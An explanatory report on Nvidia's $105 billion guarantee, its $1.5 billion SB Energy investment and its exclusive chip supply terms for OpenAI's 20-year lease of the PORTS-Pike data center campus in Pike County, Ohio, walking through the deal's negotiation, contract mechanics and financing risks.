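# Nvidia's stake, exclusive chip supply and guarantee in OpenAI's Ohio data center deal

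## The companies, the Ohio site and why the buildings need a guarantor

On 17 August 2026 the chip designer Nvidia agreed to back a data center campus in Pike County, Ohio. The developer SB Energy will build, own and operate the site, called the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, will lease it for 20 years. Nvidia will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and be the campus's exclusive supplier of computing equipment. It also signed a residual value guaranty, which promises SB Energy a minimum value for each finished data center in the first part of the campus if OpenAI defaults. Nvidia can owe at most $105 billion under this guarantee. Nvidia (2026) announced the deal jointly with its partners, and OpenAI (2026) published its own statement the same day. The guarantee is by far the largest of Nvidia's commitments, and it is needed largely because OpenAI's promise to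 pay rent for 20 years is not strong enough credit on its own for the buildings' financiers.

### Who owns what

SB Energy dates from 2019 and is still mostly a power company. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group run by Masayoshi Son, controls it, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. Nearly all of SB Energy's revenue comes from solar and battery projects. As of 19 November 2026, it had no operating data centers, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), a summary of the documents for SB Energy's planned stock market listing.

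OpenAI was a part-owner of SB Energy before it became the tenant in Ohio. In January 2026, OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy, and the asset manager Ares added $800 million in preferred equity, which ranks ahead of common stock. OpenAI (2026) announced the investment together with a lease on an SB Energy data center in Milam County, Texas. SB Energy also agreed to become a major customer for OpenAI's software.

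OpenAI also received warrants, which are rights to buy SB Energy shares on preset terms, for becoming the main tenant in Milam County. Their estimated value rose from $3.6 billion in January to $5.5 billion at the end of June, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. SB Energy treats the warrants as a discount on OpenAI's rent and will subtract their cost from its lease revenue over the life of the leases.

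Nvidia and SoftBank both hold shares in OpenAI. Once Nvidia's investment closes, SB Energy's shareholders will include SoftBank, OpenAI and Nvidia. SoftBank and OpenAI are also the customers at SB Energy's three data center campuses, SoftBank at one and OpenAI at the other two, according to Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy*. The SoftBank site is only 50 megawatts, so the data center business depends almost entirely on OpenAI. SB Energy warns in its prospectus that it is "substantially dependent on OpenAI", as SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026) reports.

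### The site

The campus takes its name from the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, a closed federal uranium enrichment plant at Piketon, in southern Ohio. Part of it will stand on cleaned-up land that the US Department of Energy controls. The rest will occupy about 2,700 acres of adjacent private land, which SB Energy described to federal permitting officials in its *Portsmouth Data Center*. An early Axios report, *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee*, incorrectly described a 10-year lease in central Ohio. According to the companies' own statements, the lease is for 20 years and the site is in Pike County.

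SB Energy and SoftBank plan at least 10 gigawatts of new generation for the project. Most of it would come from natural gas plants totaling 9.2 gigawatts, which US officials say Japan is funding under its 2025 trade and investment deal with the United States. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) put the cost of the power plant at $33 billion. At least $4.2 billion more will go into the regional grid, in partnership with the utility AEP Ohio. The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028 and can run largely on AEP's existing infrastructure. The rest needs new power plants and transmission lines, and construction will last until 2032. OpenAI said the schedule also depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. SB Energy applied for one of those permits, from the Army Corps of Engineers, only on 27 May 2026.

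### Buildings, computers and two kinds of gigawatt

"Land, power and shell" is the industry's term for a data center's site, electricity supply and empty building. SB Energy delivers all of these, as well as the racks that hold the servers, and the customer brings the servers and chips. OpenAI's lease and Nvidia's guarantee both concern the land, power and shell, so someone has to buy the computers separately.

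SB Energy expects to spend about $173 billion over roughly six years on the data centers it has under contract, or about $20 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity. The chips will probably cost more than the buildings. Deutscher cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Ohio site is to host hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips. The Korean reporter 정 (2026) noted in *엔비디아·오픈AI 등에 업은 SB에너지, 美 나스닥 상장 추진* that Nvidia has said the first part of the campus alone could run about 1.5 million of its processors. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects OpenAI to replace the computers repeatedly as new generations of chips appear, while the buildings and the power supply stay.

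Reports give different sizes for the campus because some count the power generated and others count the power available to the computers. A gigawatt is a billion watts, enough for roughly 750,000 US homes according to Energy Connects' *OpenAI, SoftBank Invest $1 Billion in Stargate Partner SB Energy*. An IT gigawatt is a gigawatt available to the computers after cooling and other losses. The plan for PORTS-Pike is at least 10 gigawatts of generation to support 8 IT gigawatts, or about 1.25 watts of generation for every watt of computing.

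Press reports of a "10-gigawatt" data center therefore describe the same campus as the companies' figure of 8. The companies use both numbers themselves. SB Energy's law firm placed "10 GW data center" and "8 IT-GW" in consecutive sentences of Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026). On its website, SB Energy lists PORTS-Pike at 10 gigawatts, which is the larger measure, next to Milam County at about 750 megawatts, which is the smaller one. (OpenAI had announced Milam County as a 1.2-gigawatt site.)

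Nvidia's guarantee covers the first 4.25 IT gigawatts (the initial capacity). Nvidia may later choose to back the remaining 3.75 or so (the option capacity). At the ratio above, the initial capacity needs about 5.3 gigawatts of generation, which probably explains the 5-gigawatt figure in some reports.

### Why lenders care about the tenant

A developer typically borrows most of the cost of a data center and repays the debt out of the rent. In Ohio, OpenAI will pay only as finished capacity becomes available, so SB Energy has to fund years of construction before the first rent arrives. It will then collect rent for up to 20 years, so its lenders are relying on OpenAI to remain solvent into the 2040s.

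They usually summarize that judgment with a credit rating, a grade that agencies such as S&P and Moody's assign to a borrower. On S&P's scale, BBB- is the lowest "investment grade" rating, and anything from BB+ down is "speculative grade", or junk. As the Chinese financial reporter 鲍 explained in *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级*, insurers, banks and other institutions with conservative investment rules buy investment-grade debt far more freely than junk, so a borrower that reaches investment grade has access to a much larger pool of money.

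Three weeks after OpenAI signed the Ohio lease, its bankers were still pressing for such a rating, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026). According to 鲍, the obstacle is that the leading AI companies have had large revenues and valuations near $1 trillion but no steady profits, because computing, research and salaries cost so much. A high valuation gives lenders some comfort, since a company can sell shares to pay its debts. But the valuation can collapse just when lenders need it, so they would rather see cash left over each year. OpenAI says it will pay for the Ohio capacity partly from revenue and partly from capital raised from investors.

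In July 2026 S&P cut the credit rating of Oracle, a software and cloud company that acts as a landlord to OpenAI, from BBB to BBB-, one step above junk. It named OpenAI as a key credit risk. OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracted future business, and S&P warned that Oracle would have a great deal of idle data center capacity if OpenAI got into trouble, according to 董, in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*. S&P also objected to Oracle's fast-rising capital spending. Oracle earns more than $20 billion a year in operating profit, while SB Energy is much smaller, with revenue of $177 million in the first nine months of 2026.

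The investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) argues in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that an investment-grade rating on debt for AI chips has to rest on the borrower's own standing, the contracts the chips will serve, or the supplier's credit. The same reasoning applies reasonably well to buildings, although a building with a power connection is probably easier to re-let than a used chip is to resell. In Ohio the borrower is a small company with no finished data centers and the contract is with OpenAI, so that leaves the credit of the supplier, Nvidia.

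A deal by OpenAI's rival Anthropic gives a rough idea of what a guarantor is worth. In 2026 Anthropic arranged $35 billion of debt financing for chips, and the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt. About $4.4 billion had no guarantee and depended on Anthropic's own credit, which the smaller agency KBRA had rated BB+. The guaranteed debt paid 5.75% interest and the unguaranteed debt yielded about 8.5%, according to 许, in *Anthropic信用评级曝光*. On $10 billion of borrowing, that gap comes to about $275 million a year. The gap somewhat overstates the effect of the guarantee, because the unguaranteed debt also ranked behind the rest for repayment, and lenders charge extra for that.

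The Ohio deal also requires OpenAI to find another guarantor for the option capacity if Nvidia decides not to back it, SiliconANGLE reported from the prospectus. So SB Energy wants a stronger company to guarantee OpenAI's lease on the whole campus, and Nvidia has so far agreed to do so for a little over half of it.

### Four kinds of support that reports run together

Coverage of AI deals tends to add up every dollar figure that connects two companies. A chip supplier can be involved with a customer's project in at least four ways, and they carry quite different risks:

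- Buying shares. The supplier pays cash now and owns part of a company, whose value may rise or fall. Nvidia's $1.5 billion for SB Energy is of this kind.
- Guaranteeing an obligation. The supplier may pay nothing now and perhaps nothing ever. It has a contingent liability, a sum it owes only if a stated event happens, such as a tenant's default. The $105 billion belongs here: it is a ceiling on what Nvidia might one day owe, and Nvidia has not invested or spent it.
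- Lending. The supplier hands over cash now and the borrower must return it with interest. The August announcements include no loan from Nvidia.
- Selling chips. Cash flows to the supplier. This is Nvidia's ordinary business, and the reason it cares who occupies the building.

Vendor financing means that a seller lends to a customer, invests in it or guarantees its debts so that the customer can buy. Circular financing means that a supplier's money or credit supports customers who then spend on the supplier's products. Calling a deal "circular" is usually an accusation, because it suggests that some of the supplier's sales would not exist without its own support. Axios predicted on the day of the announcement that the Ohio deal would revive fears of a "circular" AI bubble. Huang had already rejected the label in a post on X, arguing that "OpenAI will pay the lease."

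## The negotiation, the $1.5 billion stake and the exclusive supply terms

On 26 July 2026, three weeks before the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was discussing guarantees of roughly $250 billion, more than twice the amount in the signed deal. The larger guarantees would have let OpenAI lease the whole campus. They would have backed the lease and the construction debt (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). The talks also covered a separate arrangement for up to $350 billion of chip financing.

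Investors disliked the idea, and Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day when the reports came out, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026). Michael Burry described the plan as "around and around we go." He is an investor famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, and he was betting against Nvidia's shares at the time.

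On 10 August Nvidia announced preliminary agreements with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI computing. Its shares fell 2.9% that day, according to State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026). Four days later the Journal reported that Nvidia had cut the planned guarantee to less than $120 billion after investors objected to the risk. The guarantee would cover only the first phase, about half of the campus, and the companies would deal with the rest later, according to Patrizio's *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (2026). Alan Howard, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Patrizio that Nvidia had been "sticking their neck out a bit too far."

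The companies signed on 17 August at $105 billion, and Nvidia's shares traded near a record high that day. State of AI argues that investors welcomed the figure only because they had been expecting $250 billion. That is plausible, but share prices move by a few percent for many reasons. A smaller guarantee is also less risky for Nvidia's shareholders.

### Most of the cut came from covering less of the campus

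| Date (2026) | Guarantee | Capacity covered | Cover per IT gigawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 July (press report) | about $250 billion | whole campus, 8 IT gigawatts | about $31 billion |
| 14 August (press report) | less than $120 billion | first phase, about half | less than about $28 billion, if the phase was 4.25 IT gigawatts |
| 17 August (signed) | up to $105 billion | 4.25 IT gigawatts | about $24.7 billion |

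On the same measure, the cover per gigawatt fell by about 21%, so Nvidia did more than reduce the number of gigawatts. Dividing $250 billion by the 10 gigawatts in the July reports gives $25 billion per gigawatt, almost the same as the final $24.7 billion, but these figures aren't comparable because the 10 gigawatts refer to power generation and the final 4.25 refer to power for the computers.

At July's rate, a guarantee for 4.25 IT gigawatts would have been about $133 billion. Covering fewer gigawatts therefore accounts for about $117 billion of the $145 billion cut, or four-fifths, and lower cover per gigawatt accounts for the other $28 billion. (If the lower rate is applied first, the share due to fewer gigawatts is about 64%.) This estimate is rough because the July figure came from unnamed people describing unfinished talks, but that figure would have to be more than $50 billion too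 high for the cover per gigawatt to have stayed the same. One possible reason for the lower rate is that the July plan included construction debt, whereas the signed guarantee takes effect only once a data center is finished and its lease starts.

The rest of the campus became the option capacity, so Nvidia postponed much of the commitment and alone decides whether to make it. Backing this capacity at the same rate would add about $93 billion and bring the total to almost $198 billion. On the day of the signing, Lilly (2026) pointed out in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* that Nvidia could still end up spending much more in the long run. Nvidia's announcement gives no deadline for the decision and no price for the extra cover. The contract refers to a schedule for adjusting the guaranteed total, but Nvidia left that schedule out of its public filing.

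### What the $1.5 billion buys

Nvidia announced the $1.5 billion as an investment in SB Energy without disclosing an ownership percentage, valuation, class of shares or board rights. SB Energy's prospectus, published about two weeks later, gave some of these details and showed that Nvidia had committed $3 billion in total, in two equal parts.

Nvidia is investing the $1.5 billion from the August announcement through a prepaid forward contract, paying now and receiving its shares later. It signed the contract on 17 August, according to SentiSense's *SB Energy files for IPO backed by Nvidia's $3 billion investment*. The number of shares depends on the price in SB Energy's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Nvidia will get its shares at 90% of the IPO price, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Route 23, Ohio*, a review of the prospectus and its November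 amendment. At that discount, $1.5 billion will buy shares worth about $1.67 billion at the IPO price.

Nvidia agreed to buy another $1.5 billion of shares at the full IPO price, in a private sale at the same time as the offering. This commitment lapses if the sale has not closed by 15 May 2027.

Nvidia has paid for shares in SB Energy but has not yet received them, although TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* describes it as already having a stake. According to Renaissance Capital, SB Energy expects Nvidia to hold "Class N" common stock once the prepaid contract settles and the private sale closes. This appears to be the new class of non-voting shares that w.media found in the prospectus. Non-voting shareholders don't elect directors, so the shares will give Nvidia little formal control. SB Energy could still grant Nvidia a board seat by contract, but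 the August announcement doesn't mention one.

Nobody can yet calculate Nvidia's percentage stake, because SB Energy had not set a price range or a number of shares when it filed for the IPO. Nvidia's two purchases together would be worth about $3.17 billion at the IPO price. Nvidia would own about 6% of SB Energy if the offering valued the company at a hypothetical $50 billion, or about 11% at a hypothetical $30 billion.

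Accounts of what the money is for differ:

- Nvidia's announcement mentions SB Energy's growth and its commitments to the Ohio community.
- Lilly describes it as money for the regional grid and site development.
- The prospectus says "general corporate purposes", according to Quartr.

The prospectus is probably the most reliable source, since SB Energy is legally responsible for its accuracy. Its wording allows SB Energy to spend the money in Texas, on solar farms or on salaries.

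The $1.5 billion that Nvidia paid in cash at the outset is about 1.4% of the guarantee cap and less than 1% of what SB Energy expects to spend on data centers. But it is a large sum for SB Energy, which had $997 million in unrestricted cash on 30 September.

### What Nvidia's exclusivity covers

OpenAI will equip the campus with Nvidia's DSX platform, a complete design for an AI data center. Exclusivity therefore covers the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most of the AI calculations, the general-purpose processors that work alongside them, the networking equipment that connects them, and the software that manages the installation.

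The most detailed public version of the terms is the form of the guarantee contract, which Nvidia filed with its quarterly report on 26 August. In it, Nvidia and SB Energy's landlord company agree that the building will "exclusively install and deploy NVIDIA reference architecture" for at least 20 years after its lease begins. A reference architecture is a standard design that specifies a system's components and how they fit together. Other manufacturers can build servers to such a design, so Nvidia does not have to make every machine itself. Nvidia expects the guaranteed data centers to enter service between 2028 and 2030, so their exclusivity terms should last until at least 2048 to 2050.

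This promise applies to the building, so if OpenAI left, SB Energy's next tenant would probably have to use Nvidia equipment too. That helps Nvidia, but it could make the building harder to let by ruling out tenants who prefer other chips.

Several details are missing from the public documents. In its regulatory filing on the day of the signing, Nvidia wrote that OpenAI would use the DSX platform "subject to limited exceptions", but State of AI points out that Nvidia did not define them. The exceptions could be as minor as a few test machines, or they could let OpenAI run a rival's chips in part of a building. Nvidia also blacked out the list of equipment in the exclusivity clause and the sentence after it. The contract refers to a separate letter agreement that sets out what Nvidia receives in return for the guarantee, but Nvidia blacked out the name of the other party to that letter.

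It's also unclear from the public text whether the exclusivity can outlast the guarantee. That would be the best outcome for Nvidia, which would keep the exclusive site without the liability. Nvidia's obligations end early if, for example, OpenAI obtains a good enough credit rating. The exclusivity clause sets a minimum of 20 years, but it is part of the contract that would then terminate.

It is also unclear whether Nvidia's exclusivity covers the option capacity. Futurum's *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center* concludes that the deal closes the whole campus to the rival suppliers AMD and Broadcom, and Nvidia's announcement does call it the exclusive provider "at PORTS-Pike". But Nvidia's explanation of the deal, *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment, and estimates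 that the total could reach about 16 if Nvidia extended the Ohio arrangement beyond the first 4.25. So Nvidia does not seem to count the option capacity as its own yet. If it declines the option and OpenAI finds another guarantor, that guarantor might be a rival chip supplier, which would very likely want its own products in the buildings in return for taking on the risk.

### Who pays for the chips

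The guarantee does not cover the computers, which will cost more than its maximum payout. Nvidia estimates that each generation of equipment in the initial capacity could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. At about 1.5 million GPUs per generation, that is roughly $100,000 to $130,000 for each GPU and its share of the other equipment.

OpenAI has to obtain the servers and chips, but it may not own them. It could buy them with its own money, borrow against them, or rent them from a company that investors set up for the purpose. Nvidia didn't name a buyer or lender in its announcement.

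The $350 billion of chip financing in the July reports would have paid for roughly one full set of equipment, since extending Nvidia's estimate to all 8 IT gigawatts gives about $280 billion to $375 billion per generation. The companies did not announce any such financing in August. One possible source is the $500 billion that Nvidia hopes to raise with its six financial partners.

The guarantee contract also allows for Nvidia to own some of the equipment at the site. It defines "Guarantor Property" as equipment there that belongs to Nvidia or an affiliate, and lets Nvidia enter the building to inspect, repossess, remove or sell it. SB Energy gives up any claim to that equipment, and OpenAI must pay the replacement cost if it loses or damages any. An equipment lessor would want terms like these. The lawyers evidently prepared for the possibility that Nvidia would rent chips to OpenAI, though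 the terms don't show that it has agreed to. If it did, Nvidia would have money at risk in the computers as well as in the building.

### The project since August

By mid-November SB Energy had cleared land near the first two building sites but had laid no foundations, according to satellite images that Cape Fear Advisors examined. SB Energy still listed the whole campus as "contracted but not under construction" in its November filing. In a draft agreement published for comment on 18 November, Pike County (2026) expected construction to begin in 2026. The draft provides for up to 17 data center buildings. Each would be exempt from property tax for 15 years, and the company would instead pay a total of $1.5 billion if it builds all 17.

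The permits are advancing, with changes. In October a local reporter found new applications to Ohio's environmental regulator for six data center buildings and a large gas plant (Salley, 2026, *Beyond the PORTS Fence*). *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026) reports that SB Energy halved the project area in a November permit application because of concerns about cultural sites. The planned computing capacity was still 8 IT gigawatts in the filing two days later.

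The power supply looks like the more serious problem. Portsmouth Gas DevCo has applied to Ohio's power siting board to build a 1.77-gigawatt gas plant, with hearings on 10 December and 6 January. In mid-November its 5-gigawatt plant was still in pre-application, and nobody had applied to build the gas pipeline. A new high-voltage line from AEP was further along. Japan is supposed to fund the gas plants under its investment deal with the United States, but SB Energy stated that it had no agreement, binding or non-binding, with any government body on their funding, construction or ownership. On 10 November SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge to back out of some reservations for power equipment, though SB Energy says it still has access to the turbines it needs.

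SB Energy also still has to raise the money. At about $20 billion per gigawatt, the initial capacity would cost around $85 billion. SB Energy had $4.6 billion of debt company-wide on 30 September. In May the company closed its largest project financing to date, a $999 million issue of junk-rated notes for a 70-megawatt project, according to Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised it on the sale.

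The Ohio borrowing will probably have to wait for SB Energy's IPO. People with knowledge of the plans told Rooprai and Bautzer (*Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*) that SB Energy would first determine how much equity it could raise, from an IPO and perhaps from SoftBank, and then seek project loans and possibly bonds. SB Energy filed for the IPO around the start of September, but has since considered delaying it until December or next year, according to The Information. A late IPO would also delay Nvidia's second $1.5 billion, and could cancel it if the IPO slipped past mid-May.

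Cape Fear Advisors reported that OpenAI can terminate the leases if SB Energy misses certain milestones, and that SB Energy can terminate them if the required credit support doesn't arrive on time. As of early December 2026, there were no public reports that Nvidia had taken up the option capacity or that the companies had changed the $105 billion cap.

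## How the $105 billion guarantee works

In *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings*, Dina (2026) compares Nvidia's promise of a minimum value for each building to the arrangement behind a car lease. The comparison helps with the arithmetic but is misleading about timing. A car's residual value matters when the lease ends, whereas the Ohio guarantee expires on the lease's 20th anniversary and pays out only if OpenAI defaults before then. If OpenAI pays its rent for 20 years and the building is then worth nothing, Nvidia owes nothing.

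Nvidia disclosed the arrangement on 17 August in a Form 8-K, the notice that US listed companies file after major events. The notice described "multiple residual value guaranties" (quoted in Universal Asset Owners, 2026). Nine days later, Nvidia filed the form of the contract, but blacked out many of the terms, including the formula for what it would owe, and left out the schedule of guaranteed values. The remaining text still shows most of the steps by which a missed rent payment could lead to Nvidia owing money.

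### One contract for each building

OpenAI signed 17 leases for about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to 李's account of SB Energy's draft prospectus, *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证*. Nvidia's guarantees cover 4.25 gigawatts in nine phases. The average lease and the average phase are both about 0.47 gigawatts, so a phase is very probably one lease on one building, with its own copy of the guarantee. The guaranteed value would average about $11.7 billion per phase, though the phases may differ.

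Nvidia signs each copy of the guarantee with the SB Energy subsidiary that owns the building. The tenant is an OpenAI company, and a parent company guarantees everything the tenant owes under the lease. Another SB Energy affiliate buys the electricity and promises the grid operator that the necessary transmission upgrades will be completed. According to the contract, SB Energy's companies agreed to all this "if and only if" Nvidia signed the guarantee.

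Because the contracts are separate, OpenAI could in principle stop paying for one building and keep the others, and Nvidia would face a claim on that phase only. An OpenAI insolvency would probably affect all nine phases at once, since every lease would depend on OpenAI.

### When Nvidia's obligation begins

Each guarantee takes effect when its lease begins, subject to an exception that Nvidia blacked out. Nvidia doesn't have to make the main payment, the "covered loss", until the building also meets the contract's "RFS conditions". RFS evidently stands for "ready for service", since Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, referred to data centers "reaching service-ready status" in a statement that Jon Peddie Research quoted. She expects the first to reach that status in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, which starts in early 2028. No building is ready yet, so Nvidia cannot currently owe a covered loss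 on any of them.

The guarantee gives lenders little protection against a half-built data center. If OpenAI failed during construction, SB Energy would have to finish the building to the standard in the lease before it could claim the covered loss. If finishing it no longer made commercial sense, SB Energy and Nvidia could agree to abandon the building, which would end the guarantee. The guarantee on a building also ends if OpenAI uses its right to terminate the lease over a missed milestone.

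Nvidia might still owe something on an unfinished building in some circumstances, because the contract defines a "Pre-RFS Termination Payment". Nvidia blacked out both the payment's components and whatever clause uses the term.

SB Energy nonetheless told investors that its ability to finance the Ohio data centers depends heavily on Nvidia's guarantee, 李 reports. That is consistent with a guarantee that starts late, because construction lenders generally expect longer-term lenders to pay them off when a building is finished, and in Ohio those longer-term lenders would have Nvidia's guarantee backing the rent. The construction lenders would still bear most of the risk that SB Energy builds late or not at all.

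### How much Nvidia can owe

The calculation starts from the guaranteed minimum value, which is the amount Nvidia promises a building will be worth if OpenAI defaults. The missing schedule lists this amount for each building and how it changes over time. According to the contract Nvidia filed, the guaranteed values consist of "data center, power, and transmission related costs", so they include more than the building. This probably helps explain why the guarantee comes to about $24.7 billion per IT gigawatt, while SB Energy expects its data centers to cost about $20 billion per gigawatt.

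According to State of AI's summary of the 8-K, the covered loss is the guaranteed minimum value minus whatever SB Energy recovers through a replacement lease or a sale. A sale counts at the cash price SB Energy receives after transaction costs, up to a limit. If SB Energy recovers more than the guaranteed value, the covered loss is zero.

The real formula is probably more complicated. Nvidia blacked out both the formula and the discount rate, the percentage used to convert future payments into today's money. The formula may need a discount rate because a replacement tenant would pay rent over many years. The contract also defines SB Energy's rate of return on its own money after debt payments, but doesn't show where that figure is used. If it is used to calculate the covered loss, Nvidia is protecting SB Energy's lenders and some of its profit.

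Each building has its own liability cap. Nvidia redacted the name of the amount that sets the cap, but that amount appears in the same schedule as the guaranteed minimum value, so the two are probably the same. The caps on all the initial guarantees cannot total more than $105 billion.

State of AI asked on the day of the 8-K whether the $105 billion applied before or after deducting SB Energy's proceeds from a new tenant or a sale. The contract largely settles this, because the cap applies to the covered loss, which already accounts for those proceeds. If the caps do equal the guaranteed values, Nvidia would owe the full $105 billion only if OpenAI defaulted on all nine buildings before the guaranteed values had fallen and SB Energy recovered nothing from any building.

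Nvidia can also owe running costs while it decides what to do with a building, and some of those payments don't count toward the building's cap. Nvidia could therefore owe somewhat more for one building than the guaranteed value. The $105 billion limit applies to total liability under all the guarantees, so it should include these costs too, although some exceptions to the individual caps depend on blacked-out text.

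Nvidia's exposure will rise as SB Energy completes the nine phases, then fall as OpenAI pays. The guaranteed value of the first building may already be falling when the last guarantee takes effect, in which case Nvidia's total exposure would never reach $105 billion.

How fast the guaranteed value falls depends on the missing schedule. If a phase's guaranteed value started at $10 billion and fell in a straight line to zero over the 20 years, $5 billion would be left after ten. If it fell like the balance of a 20-year mortgage at 7% interest, about $6.6 billion would be left, because early mortgage payments go mostly to interest. A schedule designed to protect lenders would probably look more like the mortgage.

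### From a missed payment to a claim

The 8-K names two triggers, OpenAI's failure to make payments under a lease and an insolvency that puts it in default. The contract adds a condition: SB Energy must have the right to terminate the lease and must actually intend to do so. For a missed payment, the process is roughly this:

1. SB Energy notifies Nvidia of the default. Nvidia may pay on OpenAI's behalf and stop the process there, but it has no duty to.
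2. If neither company pays within the time allowed, the missed payment becomes a "Monetary Default".
3. If SB Energy then intends to terminate the lease, it sends Nvidia a formal notice that the guarantee has been triggered.
4. Nvidia gets a period to check the claim, during which it pays certain costs. It blacked out both the length of the period and the description of the costs.
5. Before the period ends, Nvidia chooses what should happen to the building. SB Energy cannot terminate the lease before then.

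OpenAI can breach a lease in other ways, such as by neglecting maintenance, but Nvidia would be liable only if the breach led to unpaid bills or insolvency.

As long as Nvidia keeps making certain payments, SB Energy may enforce the guarantee only while it is also seeking payment from OpenAI's parent company and from any insurance the tenant has against lost rent. Any money it collects from those sources lowers Nvidia's cap by the same amount. If Nvidia has already paid the covered loss, the money goes to Nvidia.

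OpenAI and SB Energy need Nvidia's written consent to amend the lease or the power agreements, and Nvidia isn't liable for the results of any change it did not approve. Without these terms, they could agree to a higher rent and leave Nvidia with a larger bill. Nvidia cannot transfer its obligation to another company without SB Energy's consent.

### Nvidia's choices after a default

The contract gives Nvidia five options for a building whose tenant has defaulted:

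- Take over the lease, either itself or through another company that it names.
- Have SB Energy look for a replacement tenant.
- Have SB Energy put the building up for sale.
- Let the lease end.
- Wait for up to a year after the checking period, while paying certain costs, and then choose one of the other four.

The visible text of the contract Nvidia filed lets Nvidia choose among the options, although SB Energy can apparently demand a search for a new tenant in some situations. Dina describes a fixed order that isn't in the visible text, in which SB Energy tries to find a tenant at the same price, then tries to sell, and only then turns to Nvidia for the remaining shortfall. The detailed terms of the first four options are blacked out and could impose an order. But Nvidia would start paying sooner than Dina's account suggests, because it has to pay some costs while it checks the claim.

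The option to wait could be valuable because the worst time to sell a data center built for OpenAI would probably be just after OpenAI had failed, when other AI companies might also be short of money. Waiting a year would let Nvidia look for a tenant before accepting a low price, but Nvidia would have to make a year of payments on a building that might be empty.

Taking over the lease would keep the building in use without a sale. Nvidia would owe no covered loss, and it could name an AI cloud (a company that buys AI chips and rents out their use) as the new tenant. Nvidia may well prefer this option, since it argues that its equipment is versatile enough for many customers to use the site. This option would also protect Nvidia's later chip sales at the campus, but someone would have to take on the remaining years of rent.

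The outcome is least clear if Nvidia lets the lease end. SB Energy would be left with an empty, unsold building, so the parties would need some other way to value it. Nvidia might owe the whole guaranteed value, but the public text doesn't settle this.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose OpenAI defaults on one building with 15 years left on its lease, when the guaranteed minimum value is $10 billion and the rent is $1 billion a year. These numbers are invented. Nvidia redacted the real formula and discount rate, so the calculation uses the simplest version of the covered loss, which is the guaranteed value minus net proceeds. It also ignores power costs, security deposits and whatever Nvidia pays while it decides what to do.

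If Nvidia chooses a sale and SB Energy receives $7 billion after transaction costs, the covered loss is $3 billion. Nvidia pays that once, and its obligations on this building end.

If Nvidia takes over the lease instead, it pays no covered loss but owes $1 billion a year for 15 years. The result then depends on what it can earn from the building:

| Outcome | Nvidia's cost before any repayment by OpenAI |
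| --- | --- |
| Sale for $7 billion net | $3 billion, paid at once |
| Takeover, with a subtenant paying $800 million a year | $200 million a year, or $3 billion over 15 years |
| Takeover, empty for two years, then the same subtenant | $4.6 billion over 15 years |
| Takeover, with no subtenant | $15 billion over 15 years |

If there is a subtenant from the first day, the takeover costs Nvidia $3 billion in total, the same as the sale, but it is the better deal because most of the money is due years later. The last outcome is much worse than the sale, and worse than paying the full guaranteed value of $10 billion.

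The liability cap might not help Nvidia in that case, because it limits what Nvidia owes under the guarantee, while a company that takes over a lease owes rent under the lease. The blacked-out takeover terms may include a separate limit or a way out. If they don't, Nvidia would probably take over a building only if it was confident of filling it or another company was ready to become the tenant.

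The hypothetical rent is in a realistic range. SB Energy estimates its backlog of contracted business at $439 billion, most of it from data center leases for 8.8 gigawatts of capacity, according to Quartr. Spread over 20 years and scaled to an average Ohio phase, that is about $1.2 billion a year.

### Whether OpenAI would pay Nvidia back

OpenAI has promised to "reimburse and indemnify NVIDIA for any and all amounts actually paid", according to the 8-K. In the example, it would owe Nvidia the $3 billion. State of AI points out that this is circular, since Nvidia pays when OpenAI can't pay its rent, and OpenAI then has to find the money to repay Nvidia.

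The objection is strong if OpenAI is insolvent. Nvidia would be one creditor among many, and nothing in the public documents gives it collateral for this claim. The guarantee contract also requires Nvidia to hand over certain recoveries from OpenAI to SB Energy until SB Energy has received the whole covered loss. Nvidia agreed to seek repayment only from the tenant and its parent, so it can't recover from SB Energy or claim the building. If OpenAI's creditors eventually got 20 cents on the dollar, Nvidia would recover $600 million of its $3 billion.

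A missed payment can trigger the guarantee even if OpenAI is solvent, so State of AI goes too far in arguing that the indemnity "only ever comes due" when Nvidia can't collect on it. OpenAI might be short of cash for a few months and recover later, or it might have plenty of money but decide that one of its buildings was no longer worth the rent. The indemnity leaves a solvent OpenAI with little to gain from abandoning that building, because it would owe Nvidia whatever Nvidia had paid. Without the indemnity, OpenAI could leave Nvidia with much of the loss.

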